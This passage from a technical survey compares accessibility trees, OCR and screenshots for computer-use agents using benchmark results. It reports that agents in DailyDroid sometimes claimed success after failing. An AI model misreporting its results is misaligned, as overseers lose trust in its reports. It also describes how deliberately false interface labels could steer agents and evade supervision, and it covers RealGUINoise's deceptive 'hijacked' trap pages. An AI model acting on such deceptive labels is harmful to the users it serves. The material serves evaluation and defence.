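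Some applications draw their whole working area as a picture. Vardanyan names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva, which rely mainly on the HTML canvas, a region that a page's code paints pixel by pixel. The browser's tree has no separate nodes for the cells or shapes inside it. Remote desktops have the same limitation because the local computer receives an image of the remote screen. The local tree typically lists the viewer's window and toolbar but none of the programs shown inside. An agent then has to work from the pixels, unless someone can install software on the remote machine to read its tree.

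### DailyDroid

In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent gains from seeing the screen as well as the tree. Their benchmark, DailyDroid, has 75 everyday tasks, three for each of 25 Android apps. The tasks range from simple ones, such as setting an alarm for 6:30, to hard ones, such as commenting on a YouTube video and then saving it to a playlist.

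The agent used AutoTask, an open-source framework that converts the Android tree into simplified HTML. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, attempted each task once with the text alone and once with the text and a screenshot, for a total of 300 runs. Each run had a limit of ten steps. The researchers checked every outcome by hand because the agent sometimes reported success when it had failed.

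The table combines failures that ended a run early with those of the same kind that appeared later. Excluding cost, each column totals 75 runs.

| Outcome | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, text and screenshot | o4-mini, text | o4-mini, text and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 (26.7%) | 24 (32.0%) | 22 (29.3%) | 25 (33.3%) |
| Could not retrieve the full interface | 27 | 27 | 25 | 25 |
| Could not identify the necessary element | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
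| Ambiguous or counter-intuitive interface | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Could not carry out the action | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Model chose the wrong action | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Missed a mistake or the end of the task | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reached the step limit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Impossible or ambiguous task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $0.095 | $2.459 | $0.008 | $0.191 |

Screenshots added four successes for GPT-4o and three for o4-mini. With only one attempt per task, differences this small could easily be chance.

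The screenshots helped so little mainly because the agent could press only what the tree listed. It failed to retrieve the interface in 25 to 27 of the 75 tasks, and adding a screenshot did not change that number for either model. When the agent tried to create a Reddit post or view an Instagram post, the elements it needed were missing. In other tasks the tree lacked a single component, such as Calendar's box for an event title or Clock's control for choosing a time. In several runs the model worked out the right next step from the screenshot, but the element wasn't in the tree, and the agent sometimes kept exploring until it ran out of steps.

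Screenshots were more useful when the tree contained the element but described it badly. For example, the agent couldn't find the button to hang up a phone call from text alone, but when given a screenshot, it recognised the red icon and pressed it. With screenshots, wrong choices fell from ten to seven for GPT-4o and from seven to three for o4-mini. The models did use the screenshots, then, but these could help only in the minority of runs where the tree was good enough to act on.

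Some of the retrieval failures may come from the test setup rather than the apps. The DailyDroid team acknowledge that AutoTask's conversion rules may not work well on apps outside the datasets its developers validated it on. They first tried a newer emulated phone with the latest Android, but its accessibility service couldn't fetch detailed trees for most system apps, so they went back to Android 11. They also stopped runs when they judged a problem fatal, usually after four or five steps, and a few of those runs might have recovered.

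Successful runs with screenshots cost about 26 times as much as those without for GPT-4o, and 25 times as much for o4-mini. The gap probably reflects how the software sent its images more than the price of images in general. If nearly all of the extra money went on input, the screenshots added roughly 170,000 tokens per step for either model at the prices the team used. The screenshot agent Aguvis used about 1,200 tokens for a whole step. The framework calls the model more than once per step, but hardly often enough to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

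GPT-4o and o4-mini are old models. A current model would presumably make fewer wrong choices, but it would still hit the same retrieval failures if it could act only through AutoTask's list. An agent that taps by screen coordinates could reach an element that the tree left out. DailyDroid did not test screenshots alone, because the framework did not support it, so the results can't show whether such an agent would have done better overall.

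The team recommend giving agents text before screenshots, partly for privacy. Screenshots can expose photographs and other content that an accessibility tree often leaves out. The privacy benefit is smaller for messages, because an app that works well with screen readers puts their full text in the tree.

### Labels that contradict the screen

A tree can also list things that are no longer on the screen, or never were. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a human review of Rico in which 10.6 percent of nodes matched nothing visible and 37.4 percent of screens had at least one such node. Layered windows cause a related problem. Vardanyan describes agents clicking background elements while a dialog is open, because the tree didn't show which was on top.

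Timing causes contradictions too. An agent's software may copy the DOM and take the screenshot a moment later, after a price or a clock has changed. The agent then receives two values for the same field, each correct when it was captured.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models rely on the screenshot or the structured text when the two disagree. In 120 cases from real web pages, they changed one value in the text and left the screenshot alone. In one case, a control was labeled "Reservations" on the screen but "Budget Truck" in the text. The models had to choose which value the control currently showed. The researchers also collected unedited contradictions from live websites, 42 of which involved outdated values.

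| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone | Followed the edited text | Followed the outdated text on live pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 38% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 88% |

The figures in the first two columns come from the 120 edited cases. The models could usually read the screen, so misreading doesn't explain the result. Two people given the same kind of material in a mixed sample of 120 cases followed the contradictory text only 3 percent of the time.

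Relying on the text is often sensible. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screenshot and left the text correct, the text raised accuracy from 54–59 percent to 95–100 percent. The models' mistake is to keep relying on it when the screenshot is clear. They followed labels that merely described an element in different words from those on the screen no more than 8 percent of the time. An outdated value is harder to reject because it looks like a correct one. The 42 cases come from only 11 sites, so the exact rates are uncertain.

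Models also reported elements that weren't there. Two people confirmed that 114 elements in the Android data were absent from the screen. Three of the four open models reported such elements as visible in 75 to 99 percent of cases. Qwen3-VL-30B did so in only 19 percent, but it was among the worst at rejecting outdated text. A larger model may therefore fix one of these problems but not the other.

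How an agent gives its answer strongly affects how often it follows a wrong label. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on screens with contradictory labels, it followed the label 11 percent of the time when it answered with coordinates, 90 percent when it chose a number from a list, and 98 percent when it named the element. An element-grounded agent has to choose from the list, so it can identify the right button on the screen and still pick the entry with the wrong text. But when this small model answered with coordinates, it made errors 43 percent of the time even when nothing was contradictory. Answering with coordinates also gave little protection against elements that existed only in the tree.

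In short browser tasks that needed at least two clicks, three open models failed 97 to 100 percent of the time after following a false label on the first step, even though every later screen was consistent. The models were small and limited to six clicks, and a stronger agent might notice the mistake and go back.

So far the contradictions have been accidents or harmless experiments, but someone could create them to deceive. Whoever builds a page controls its labels, and a person watching the screen normally doesn't see them. A dishonest developer could therefore make a page look ordinary to the user while giving the agent a different description of what a control does. GPT-5.4's 55 percent in the experiment with edited text gives some idea of the risk, although that test asked the model only to report a value, not to act on it.

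False labels make an agent harder to supervise. Someone watching the screen can see the agent press the wrong button but can't see the label that caused the mistake. A program that compares an entry's text with a list of forbidden actions can also miss the problem, because a false label can make a forbidden action look permitted.

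## Choosing and combining sources of screen information

An accessibility tree may give the exact state of a switch but omit the button beside it. A screenshot shows both, though its text may be too small to read. Developers therefore have to decide which sources an agent receives and which one it relies on first.

| Source | Strengths | Weaknesses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR with a UI parser | Visible text and boxes around controls, in any program | States, grouping, unfamiliar icons | Extra models to run on every screen |
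| Accessibility tree or DOM | Exact text, roles and states | Canvases, remote desktops, unnamed or outdated elements | Long lists and sometimes slow queries |
| Screenshot alone | Everything visible, including colour and layout | Small details, and exact positions for weaker models | Image tokens and extra steps for zooming |
| Combination | Controls that one source lacks | Duplicates and contradictions | The cost of each source, plus merging |

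Delays vary most for accessibility trees. In a recorded task in the Zoom meeting app, Liu and colleagues measured 0.24 to 0.85 seconds per reading, on screens with up to 468 elements. In *Windows AgentArena*, Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that Windows took from a few seconds to several minutes to return a tree, depending on the complexity of the screen. Even a five-second query at each step adds more than four minutes to a 50-step task.

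Screenshots are quick to take, but enlarging parts of them takes time. Bai and colleagues cite RegionFocus, which zooms in on relevant areas and added 66.8 percent overhead to the average run. Token costs seem to depend heavily on the software around the model, since DailyDroid's screenshots were unusually expensive. For text, Bai and colleagues describe Prune4Web, which reduces pages with more than 500 candidate elements to fewer than 20.

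### The arguments for text, pixels and both

The main argument for using text from the application is that it describes what a control does as well as how it looks. Liu and colleagues point out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to an enabled button. The tree can also offer a native press action, which lets the agent activate the button without coordinates or a mouse click, so it can't click in the wrong place.

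Advocates of pixels point out that every program with a screen can supply a screenshot, so one agent can work on a phone, a website and a desktop without a separate reader for each. Some also object that extracting a tree causes a delay, which adds up over a long task. Ramineni and colleagues, who favour trees, accept that this delay is a real drawback and treat the question as open.

Each source in a combination can cover what the other misses, as supporters argue, but a second source can also mislead the model. In Yohena and colleagues' test, OCR text made GPT-5.4 worse at reading heavily shrunken screenshots. Two sources that are useful separately may not work better together, so a combination has to be tested as a whole.

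### Windows Agent Arena

Bonatti and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons in 2024, using Windows Agent Arena, a set of 154 tasks in a working copy of Windows 11. Scripts check the final state of the computer. The researchers used the same agent, Navi, throughout and changed the software that drew numbered boxes on its screenshots. In half of the setups, the Windows accessibility tree supplied additional boxes, but the model never received the tree itself.

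| Software that read the pixels | GPT-4V, no tree | GPT-4V, with tree | GPT-4o, no tree | GPT-4o, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract and an open object detector | 8.6% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| Microsoft's in-house models | 11.3% | 13.1% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| OmniParser | 12.5% | 19.5% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Bonatti and colleagues found that adding the accessibility tree to OmniParser raised GPT-4V's success rate from 12.5 to 19.5 percent, which they describe as a 57 percent boost. The same change slightly lowered GPT-4o's success rate. Every setup was far from useful, since people completed 74.5 percent of the tasks. These models are now obsolete.

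With only 154 tasks, chance could explain many of the differences. If we treat the two OmniParser results for GPT-4V as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is

√(0.195 × 0.805/154 + 0.125 × 0.875/154) ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the gain runs from −1.2 to 15.2 points, so it includes zero. GPT-4o's fall of 0.8 points amounts to about one task and is well within the noise.

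This calculation may be too pessimistic, because both setups attempted the same tasks and some tasks are easier than others. The percentages correspond to about 30 and 19 successes. If both setups succeeded on at least 12 of the same tasks, an exact paired test would put the gain just beyond what chance usually produces, but the overlap can't be determined from the totals alone.

The full set of results gives somewhat better evidence for the tree. Bonatti and colleagues tested four models with three kinds of pixel software, each with and without the tree, for a total of 12 comparisons. The tree helped in ten and hurt in two, and the average gain was 1.9 points. If the tree made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. However, the comparisons share tasks, so they are not fully independent.

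One large difference between models, rather than sources, does survive the simple test. With OmniParser and the tree, GPT-4V beat GPT-4o by 10.9 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 19. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of source.

Navi did better on websites and Windows system tasks, where most controls have text, than in programs that rely on icons and keyboard shortcuts. Its best setup completed none of the office tasks and 8.3 percent of the tasks in small Windows utilities, compared with 27 to 33 percent in every other category. Icons may not be the only reason for the office result, since those tasks used LibreOffice. *UFO²* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes several agents' low scores in LibreOffice to the program's incomplete accessibility support.

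In another failure, Navi wrote that it would move to the red colour in a palette but chose box 59, which was yellow. Bonatti and colleagues suspect that models had rarely trained on images with hundreds of small markers. They also suggest that OmniParser did better than the other pixel-based software because its captions link each number to a description.

The researchers also tested inputs on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. GPT-4o chose the right step 24.6 percent of the time from the DOM's text alone. With a plain screenshot and a copy marked with numbered boxes from the DOM, it scored 40.7 percent, and adding boxes detected from the pixels raised that to 45.2 percent. Without the plain screenshot, the two kinds of boxes together scored 35.1 percent, slightly below either kind alone. Boxes can cover the things they mark, so an agent that receives many of them probably also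 needs a plain screenshot.

### How UFO² merges two lists

UFO², a Windows agent from Microsoft, combines the accessibility tree with visual detection. It first lists the visible, enabled controls from the tree. It then runs OmniParser 2 on the screenshot, discards any detection that overlaps too much with a listed control, and adds the rest to the list in the same format.

UFO² discards a parser box if its intersection over union (IoU) with any box from the tree exceeds 10 percent. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

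Suppose the tree places a Save button between (100, 100) and (200, 130), and the parser places it between (110, 98) and (210, 132). The boxes have areas of 3,000 and 3,400 square pixels and share 90 × 30 = 2,700. Their IoU is

2,700 / (3,000 + 3,400 − 2,700) ≈ 0.73

so UFO² keeps the tree's box and drops the parser's. This is the right result, because both boxes represent the same button.

The rule is less reliable when one control lies inside another. The text field in the settings window from the first section measures 240 × 32 pixels, an area of 7,680. If the parser finds a 24 × 24 button for clearing the text inside this field, the IoU is 576/7,680, or 7.5 percent, and UFO² keeps the button. A 32 × 32 button would have an IoU of 13.3 percent, so UFO² would discard it even if the tree had no entry for it.

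The rule can also lose names. If the tree contains an unnamed button that the parser correctly captions "Settings", discarding the parser's detection also discards the caption. A disabled Save button, by contrast, fails the first filter, so the parser's box has nothing to overlap with, and the button could return to the list without any sign that it is disabled.

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources on Windows Agent Arena and on OSWorld-W, a set of 49 Windows tasks.

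| Source of controls | Windows Agent Arena, GPT-4o | Windows Agent Arena, o1 | OSWorld-W, GPT-4o | OSWorld-W, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 23.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 24.5% |
| OmniParser 2 | 26.6% | 20.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Both | 26.6% | 27.9% | 22.4% | 28.6% |

The combination did at least as well as either source in every column, though it only matched OmniParser alone in the first. On Windows Agent Arena, it beat the tree by only about five tasks with GPT-4o and four with o1, and the standard error of each difference is about five points.

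Zhang and colleagues also report what percentage of failures with the tree alone became successes with both sources. They give a maximum of 9.86 percent, the figure for Windows Agent Arena. Their OSWorld-W results are higher, at 12.5 percent for GPT-4o and 25 percent for o1, but those probably represent only one and two tasks, respectively.

This measure counts only improvements. GPT-4o's overall score on OSWorld-W didn't change, so at least one task that succeeded with the tree must have failed with the combination. Some recoveries may also be due to chance, because an agent that retries a failed task with the same information will sometimes succeed.

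Even so, the tree left gaps. Zhang and colleagues attributed more than 62 percent of the basic version's failures on Windows Agent Arena to controls it couldn't detect. Adding the parser added about one second per step, while the language model took about ten. Because this delay is small, the parser is worth trying on any program with an incomplete tree.

### TACTILE's order of preference

TACTILE, the desktop tool that Liu and colleagues released in July 2026, ranks its sources. It uses the accessibility tree first, OCR when visible text is the best evidence, and visual control when neither describes the target well enough. If a line of OCR text overlaps a button from the tree, the tool can use the text to improve the button's label, which avoids the loss of names that UFO²'s rule can cause. Each entry records its source.

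Liu and colleagues tested the tool with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on tasks from the macOSWorld benchmark. They separated programs with useful accessibility data from those where important steps needed OCR or vision.

| Programs | Codex alone | Codex with TACTILE |
|---|---|---|
| Useful accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Limited accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% |

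The gain was larger where the trees were better, as expected. But judging from the percentages, there were only about 150 tasks in total, so the overall gain of 8.9 points has a standard error of nearly six points. The gain on programs with limited data amounts to only two tasks.

Four agents also scored higher with TACTILE on a smaller set of 96 tasks, but these results are weaker evidence. Codex rose from 38.5 to 50.0 percent, Claude Code from 33.3 to 43.8, OpenCode from 33.3 to 40.6 and Goose from 41.7 to 43.8. For each task, the score with TACTILE is the best of three settings, one of which is the agent without the tool, so it can't be lower than the original score. Taking the best of three attempts without TACTILE would probably have raised the scores too. Liu and colleagues describe these scores as an upper bound, since a real agent would have to decide in advance whether to use TACTILE.

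TACTILE's Windows support is still early, and Liu and colleagues have not yet compared the tool with stronger agents that use only screenshots. When TACTILE falls back to vision, choosing exact coordinates becomes difficult again. Liu and colleagues want future versions to compare the tree, the OCR text and the image more thoroughly, and to record why the tool switched from one source to another.

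### Comparisons from 2026

*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested nine closed models on data-science tasks in Ubuntu, first with screenshots alone and then with the accessibility tree added. The tree helped eight of the nine, with an average gain of 3.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50.6 to 56.7 percent and GPT-5 from 23.6 to 29.8, while OpenAI's older computer-use agent fell from 8.1 to 6.6.

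The benefit varied a good deal by program. With the tree, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points on tasks in Jupyter, a notebook for running code, but only three on tasks in the VS Code editor. GPT-4o lost 12 points in Jupyter. An average over many programs can therefore be a poor guide to whether a tree will help in a particular one.

An accessibility tree can help a smaller model much more. In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 desktop tasks. The model completed 7.0 percent of them using screenshots, 15.6 percent using a standard tree and 20.7 percent using a shortened, reorganised tree. A task counted as completed if either of two attempts succeeded. The gap between screenshots and the standard tree is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

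The shortened tree used only 22 percent as many tokens. It also separated open dialogs from the page behind them, which mattered on a flight-booking site with a privacy notice. The agent recognised the notice from the screenshot but clicked in the wrong place, and it tried to use the page behind the notice when given the standard tree. It closed the notice only with the shortened tree. But Takeshita and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for nine kinds of application, and a new program may need new rules.

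In *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a test of hospital paperwork, the five models also generally did better with trees than with screenshots. But its simulated websites gave every control a clean, stable identifier, which real hospital systems rarely do. The software around the model also had a large effect. Working from screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 36.3 percent of the tasks with Anthropic's own computer-use tools and only about 15 percent with the researchers' standard setup, a larger difference than most of the gains from adding a tree.

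The newest models lack a comparable test. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that supports screenshots, trees and combinations, but reports results only for screenshots, chosen because they are available on every platform. The table gives success rates on 48 tasks per platform.

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
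| Ubuntu | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |

Strong models can do a lot without a text version of the screen, since all three beat people on Ubuntu. They did much worse on macOS and iOS, but a tree wouldn't necessarily close the gap. Shen and colleagues found that agents sometimes misread text or clicked a neighbouring control, which a tree might prevent. In other failures, the agent forgot a copied value or never saved its work, and a tree would do little about those.

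In programs with good trees, then, adding the tree usually helps a little, but the benefit for the strongest current models is unknown.

### Choosing by type of application

A developer should begin by checking whether the program's accessibility tree lists each control the task needs, gives it a meaningful name, and updates its state when someone operates it. Timing a query of the tree on the busiest screen is also worthwhile. These checks are quick and can reveal problems that a benchmark average would hide.

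Two programs with the same purpose can need different sources. The basic version of UFO², with GPT-4o and no parser, completed 2.3 percent of the office tasks in Windows Agent Arena, which use LibreOffice, and 22.2 percent of those in OSWorld-W, which mostly use Microsoft 365. The tasks differ, but Zhang and colleagues also cite the much better accessibility data in Microsoft's programs as a reason for the gap.

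| Type of application | Main source | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Well-labelled websites and desktop programs | Shortened accessibility tree | Screenshot, for colour and layout |
| Programs with incomplete trees, such as LibreOffice | Screenshot with a parser | Tree entries that match something visible |
| Chat apps with partly labelled screens, such as WeChat | Tree for menus, OCR for messages | Screenshot, for pictures and cards |
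| Video editors, drawing canvases and remote desktops | Screenshot with coordinates | OCR for text, and the tree for any menus it lists |
| Screens of unlabelled icons | Screenshot with a strong vision model | A written list of what the symbols mean |

These are starting points for a trial. The developer should run the same tasks several times with the main source alone and then with the addition, and compare the results task by task. If the addition makes no clear difference, leaving it out saves time and removes a possible source of contradictions. The trial should also include degraded screens, which the next section covers.

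### When the sources disagree

When the tree and the screenshot contradict each other, the agent should first capture both again, as close together in time as possible. This resolves contradictions caused by the screen changing between the two readings. If the contradiction remains, the best source depends on what the agent needs to know.

- **What is on the screen now:** A clear screenshot is better evidence of a displayed price or an open dialog. If the tree lists a button that isn't visible, the agent should scroll or close whatever covers it before trying to press it.
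- **Exact characters:** The tree is usually better for a long account number in small type. If the screenshot shows a clearly different number, the agent should zoom in before copying either one.
- **A control that the tree lacks:** The agent can click it by its coordinates, since a missing entry is no evidence that the control is absent.
- **The state or function of a control:** Neither source is always right, so the agent needs further evidence, such as a tooltip or a message elsewhere in the program.

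Sources can agree because they share a mistake. OCR and a vision model both work from the same pixels, so both can misread a blurred 8. The accessibility tree doesn't depend on those pixels, so a match between it and the screenshot is stronger evidence than agreement between OCR and a vision model.

Suppose an agent must make sure the weekly report goes out. The tree lists the report's switch as on, but the switch looks grey in the screenshot. A second capture gives the same result. The agent could look for a "Report paused" message or the date of the next report. If it finds neither, it should leave the switch alone and ask the user, because a click would stop the report if the tree is right.

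## Testing an agent on degraded screens

A computer-use agent that succeeds at a task in a demonstration may fail at it when a cookie banner covers part of the page or the browser's zoom has changed. OCR scores on single screenshots and tests on still images, such as WinDeskGround, can't predict these failures. Developers get better evidence by running complete tasks on clean and degraded versions of the same screens.

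### A paired test

Interface noise is any change to a screen that makes it harder to read or use without changing the task or its correct result. To measure its effect, a developer runs each task on a clean screen and on an altered one, keeping everything else the same.

Suppose an agent has to turn off the weekly report in the settings window from the first section. The developer runs the task at normal size and again at 70 percent zoom, with the same model, prompt, starting state and step limit. If the developer also switched to a dark theme and the success rate fell, they couldn't tell which change caused the drop.

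Repeated runs are necessary because a model can act differently on identical screens. If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and the developer does 20 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/20) ≈ 0.126

or 12.6 percentage points. A fall from 80 to 65 percent could easily be chance. With 100 runs in each condition, the standard error is 5.7 points. It is better to spread these runs over many tasks than to repeat one task 100 times, because a single task may happen to be immune to the change.

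A person should also attempt the task on the altered screen to check that it can still be done. If a banner that can't be closed covers the only button, the agent will fail however well it reads the screen.

When an agent works from text, the developer can compare the element lists from the two screens before running the agent. If the gear disappears from the list at 70 percent zoom, the parser is at fault. If the two lists match except for their coordinates and the agent still fails, the cause is probably elsewhere.

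### Measuring the loss

Relative degradation is the share of the clean success rate that an agent loses on altered screens:

relative degradation = (*p*₍clean₎ − *p*₍noisy₎) / *p*₍clean₎

In *RealGUINoise*, a benchmark of interface noise, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that an agent called Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6 to 71.4 percent. Its relative degradation is

(85.6 − 71.4) / 85.6 ≈ 16.6 percent

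The success rate of another agent, WebVoyager, fell from 31.3 percent on clean screens to 17.9 percent on degraded ones. This loss of 13.4 percentage points was slightly smaller than Self-Operating Computer's 14.2, but WebVoyager's relative degradation was higher, at about 43 percent, because its success rate on clean screens was much lower. Evaluations should report both success rates, since an agent with low relative degradation can still be useless if it rarely succeeds on clean screens.

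These success rates are Pass@3 scores, which count a task as completed if at least one of three runs succeeds. This makes an agent look more reliable than it would be for a user who runs each task once. If every task were equally hard for Self-Operating Computer and its runs were independent, 85.6 percent would correspond to a single-run success rate of 47.6 percent, because

1 − (1 − 0.476)³ ≈ 0.856

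If all tasks were equally difficult, the noisy score would correspond to a single-run rate of 34.1 percent, and the relative degradation for single runs would be 28 percent instead of 16.6 percent. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true single-run rates are probably higher than these estimates. A developer whose agent gets only one attempt should measure single runs.

### RealGUINoise

Wu and colleagues used 42 types of noise to test seven agents on 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on Android phones. They saved copies of real websites, including Google, Amazon and the BBC, and changed the pages' code to add the noise. For the phone tasks, they altered the source code of five open-source apps. The agents could click, type and scroll on the altered screens for up to ten steps per run.

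Six of the agents used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use agent, used Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 also judged the results from a record of each run. In a pilot study, people completed a sample of the noisy tasks within the ten-step limit, and the judge agreed with human annotators on 94.4 percent of completion verdicts and 97.2 percent of safety verdicts. Those percentages could come from as few as 36 verdicts, so the judge's true error rate is uncertain.

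Noise lowered every agent's completion rate. The five web agents' rates fell by 13.8 to 42.9 percent relative to their rates on clean screens. The two phone agents each completed 40.0 percent of the tasks on clean screens (14 of 35), but with noise Mobile-Agent-E completed 25.7 percent (nine tasks) and AppAgent only 8.6 percent (three tasks).

Wu and colleagues also measured how much noise changed the agents' paths through each task. They counted the steps that one would have to substitute (*S*), delete (*D*) or insert (*I*) to turn the clean run into the noisy one, and divided by the number of steps in the clean run:

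action difference rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*₍clean₎

If an agent takes four steps in the clean run, and in the noisy run closes a banner before taking the same four steps, the rate is 1/4 = 0.25. A rate of 1 means that the number of edits equals the number of steps in the clean run.

| Type of noise | Examples | Relative degradation | Action difference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Cookie banners, pale or small text, blurred pages | 16.0% | 1.15 |
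| Behavioural | CAPTCHA tests, menus that open on hover | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Logical | Misleading or contradictory content, regional dialect | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Temporal | Slow loading, sudden redirects, incoming calls | 35.3% | 1.06 |

Visual noise reduced task completion the least but changed the agents' paths the most. They often reached the goal by a different route, which adds time and expense and gives them more chances to press something harmful.

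Reading errors may still matter despite the low figure for visual noise, because the category combines very different changes. Blurring the page and removing its colour had almost no effect on completion, while embedding one web page inside another reduced it by 100 percent. Each type of noise has only about five tasks on average, so the results for individual types are rough. Temporal noise can also cause reading errors. If software reads a page before it finishes loading, the element list may lack the button the agent needs, even if every entry in the list is correct.

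Even when both the clean and the noisy run succeeded, the average action difference rate was 0.81. Some of this is ordinary variation, since an agent may take different routes on two identical screens. But ordinary variation probably explains less than half of the 0.81, because the rate for successful runs was only 0.24 when the noise was a shadow behind the text. The rate was 1.60 for pop-ups with a very small close button.

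A low rate isn't necessarily good. AppAgent had the lowest average, 0.79, but also the lowest completion rate on noisy screens. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average, 1.34, and the highest completion rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that Self-Operating Computer kept looking for the target and revising its actions, while AppAgent may have given up early.

### Visual noise and the choice of screen representation

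The seven agents read screens in different ways, which allows a rough comparison of text with pixels.

| Agent | What the model receives | How it chooses a target | Relative degradation under visual noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text from browser tools, no screenshot | Tool calls | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
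| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, OCR text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Screenshot with marked elements, and their text | Element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and DOM | Element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Screenshot with labels, and the app's element list | Element | 62.5% |

Each of the three element-grounded agents lost more performance than any of the three coordinate-grounded ones. A plausible reason is that an element-grounded agent needs the element list, the screenshot and the software that carries out the click to be consistent. A banner or a changed layout can make them inconsistent, even if the model recognises the right button in the screenshot.

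Using extracted text doesn't by itself explain the pattern. Mobile-Agent-E, which receives OCR text, lost far less than AppAgent. OpenManus, which receives only text, lost the least, presumably because pale lettering and blur don't change the words in a page's code.

Wu and colleagues call these associations exploratory, because the agents also differ in their platforms, prompts and ways of recovering from mistakes, and one uses a different model. The samples are also small. Each phone agent completed only 14 tasks on clean screens, so 62.5 and 12.5 percent must mean that AppAgent lost five of eight successes under visual noise and Mobile-Agent-E lost one of eight. A proper test would keep one agent's model and tools fixed and change only how it selects its targets.

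Mobile-Agent-E had the better result, but it did worse on the path measurement under visual noise, with an action difference rate of 1.69 compared with 0.70 for AppAgent. Under temporal noise the order reversed, with 0.34 for Mobile-Agent-E and 1.03 for AppAgent. WebVoyager stayed between 1.03 and 1.14 for all four types of noise.

### Safety on noisy screens

Wu and colleagues scored a run as safe if the agent avoided the unsafe actions and results that annotators had listed for that task. The two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, both scored 100 percent on clean screens, but with noise they scored 80.0 and 54.3 percent. Among the web agents, Claude Computer Use had the largest relative fall, 20.3 percent (from 98.6 to 78.6 percent), and the smallest relative fall was 3.2 percent.

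Claude Computer Use was among the best at completing tasks under visual noise but had the largest fall in safety of any web agent tested across all types of noise. Completion and safety need separate scores, because an agent can finish a task after doing something it shouldn't have.

The benchmark does not let agents make real purchases or leak real data. Instead, some altered pages lead to a page that reads "You are hijacked!", and the benchmark counts reaching it as unsafe. In one run, an agent looking for a white dress clicked a deceptive banner and landed on this page. It then searched the page's source code for "white dress". By the time it returned to the shop's search box, it had run out of steps. On the clean page, it had typed the words and pressed the search button.

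Clean pages contain no such traps, so it is unsurprising that agents got near-perfect safety scores on them. The drops in these scores measure how often agents fell for traps the researchers had added, not how often an agent would do harm on ordinary websites.

### GUI-Perturbed and agents that read only pixels

A developer might try to avoid these problems by removing text extraction and giving the model only a screenshot. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three seven-billion-parameter models that work this way. All three start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and differ only in later training.

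The test has 390 items, and in each one the model must find one element on a real web page. Wang and colleagues rendered every page in four versions: the original, one at 70 percent zoom, one with smaller text, and one with new styling and shuffled buttons. They checked the items by hand and kept only those with a correct target box and a clear instruction in all four versions. Each item has two instructions, one that names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button") and one that gives its position relative to another element ("Click on the button above 'Email'").

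| Model | Named target, original | Named target, 70% zoom | Relative position, original | Relative position, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |

The zoom lowered each model's score by 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues tested each model with and without written reasoning, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of the 12 comparisons. They conclude that the models had memorised where elements tend to appear, and they saw models click where the target would have been at normal size.

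Zooming out also shrinks the elements it moves. At 70 percent zoom, a button keeps only 49 percent of its area (0.7²), so the model has to aim more accurately. A test that moved the elements without shrinking them would separate the effects of position and size.

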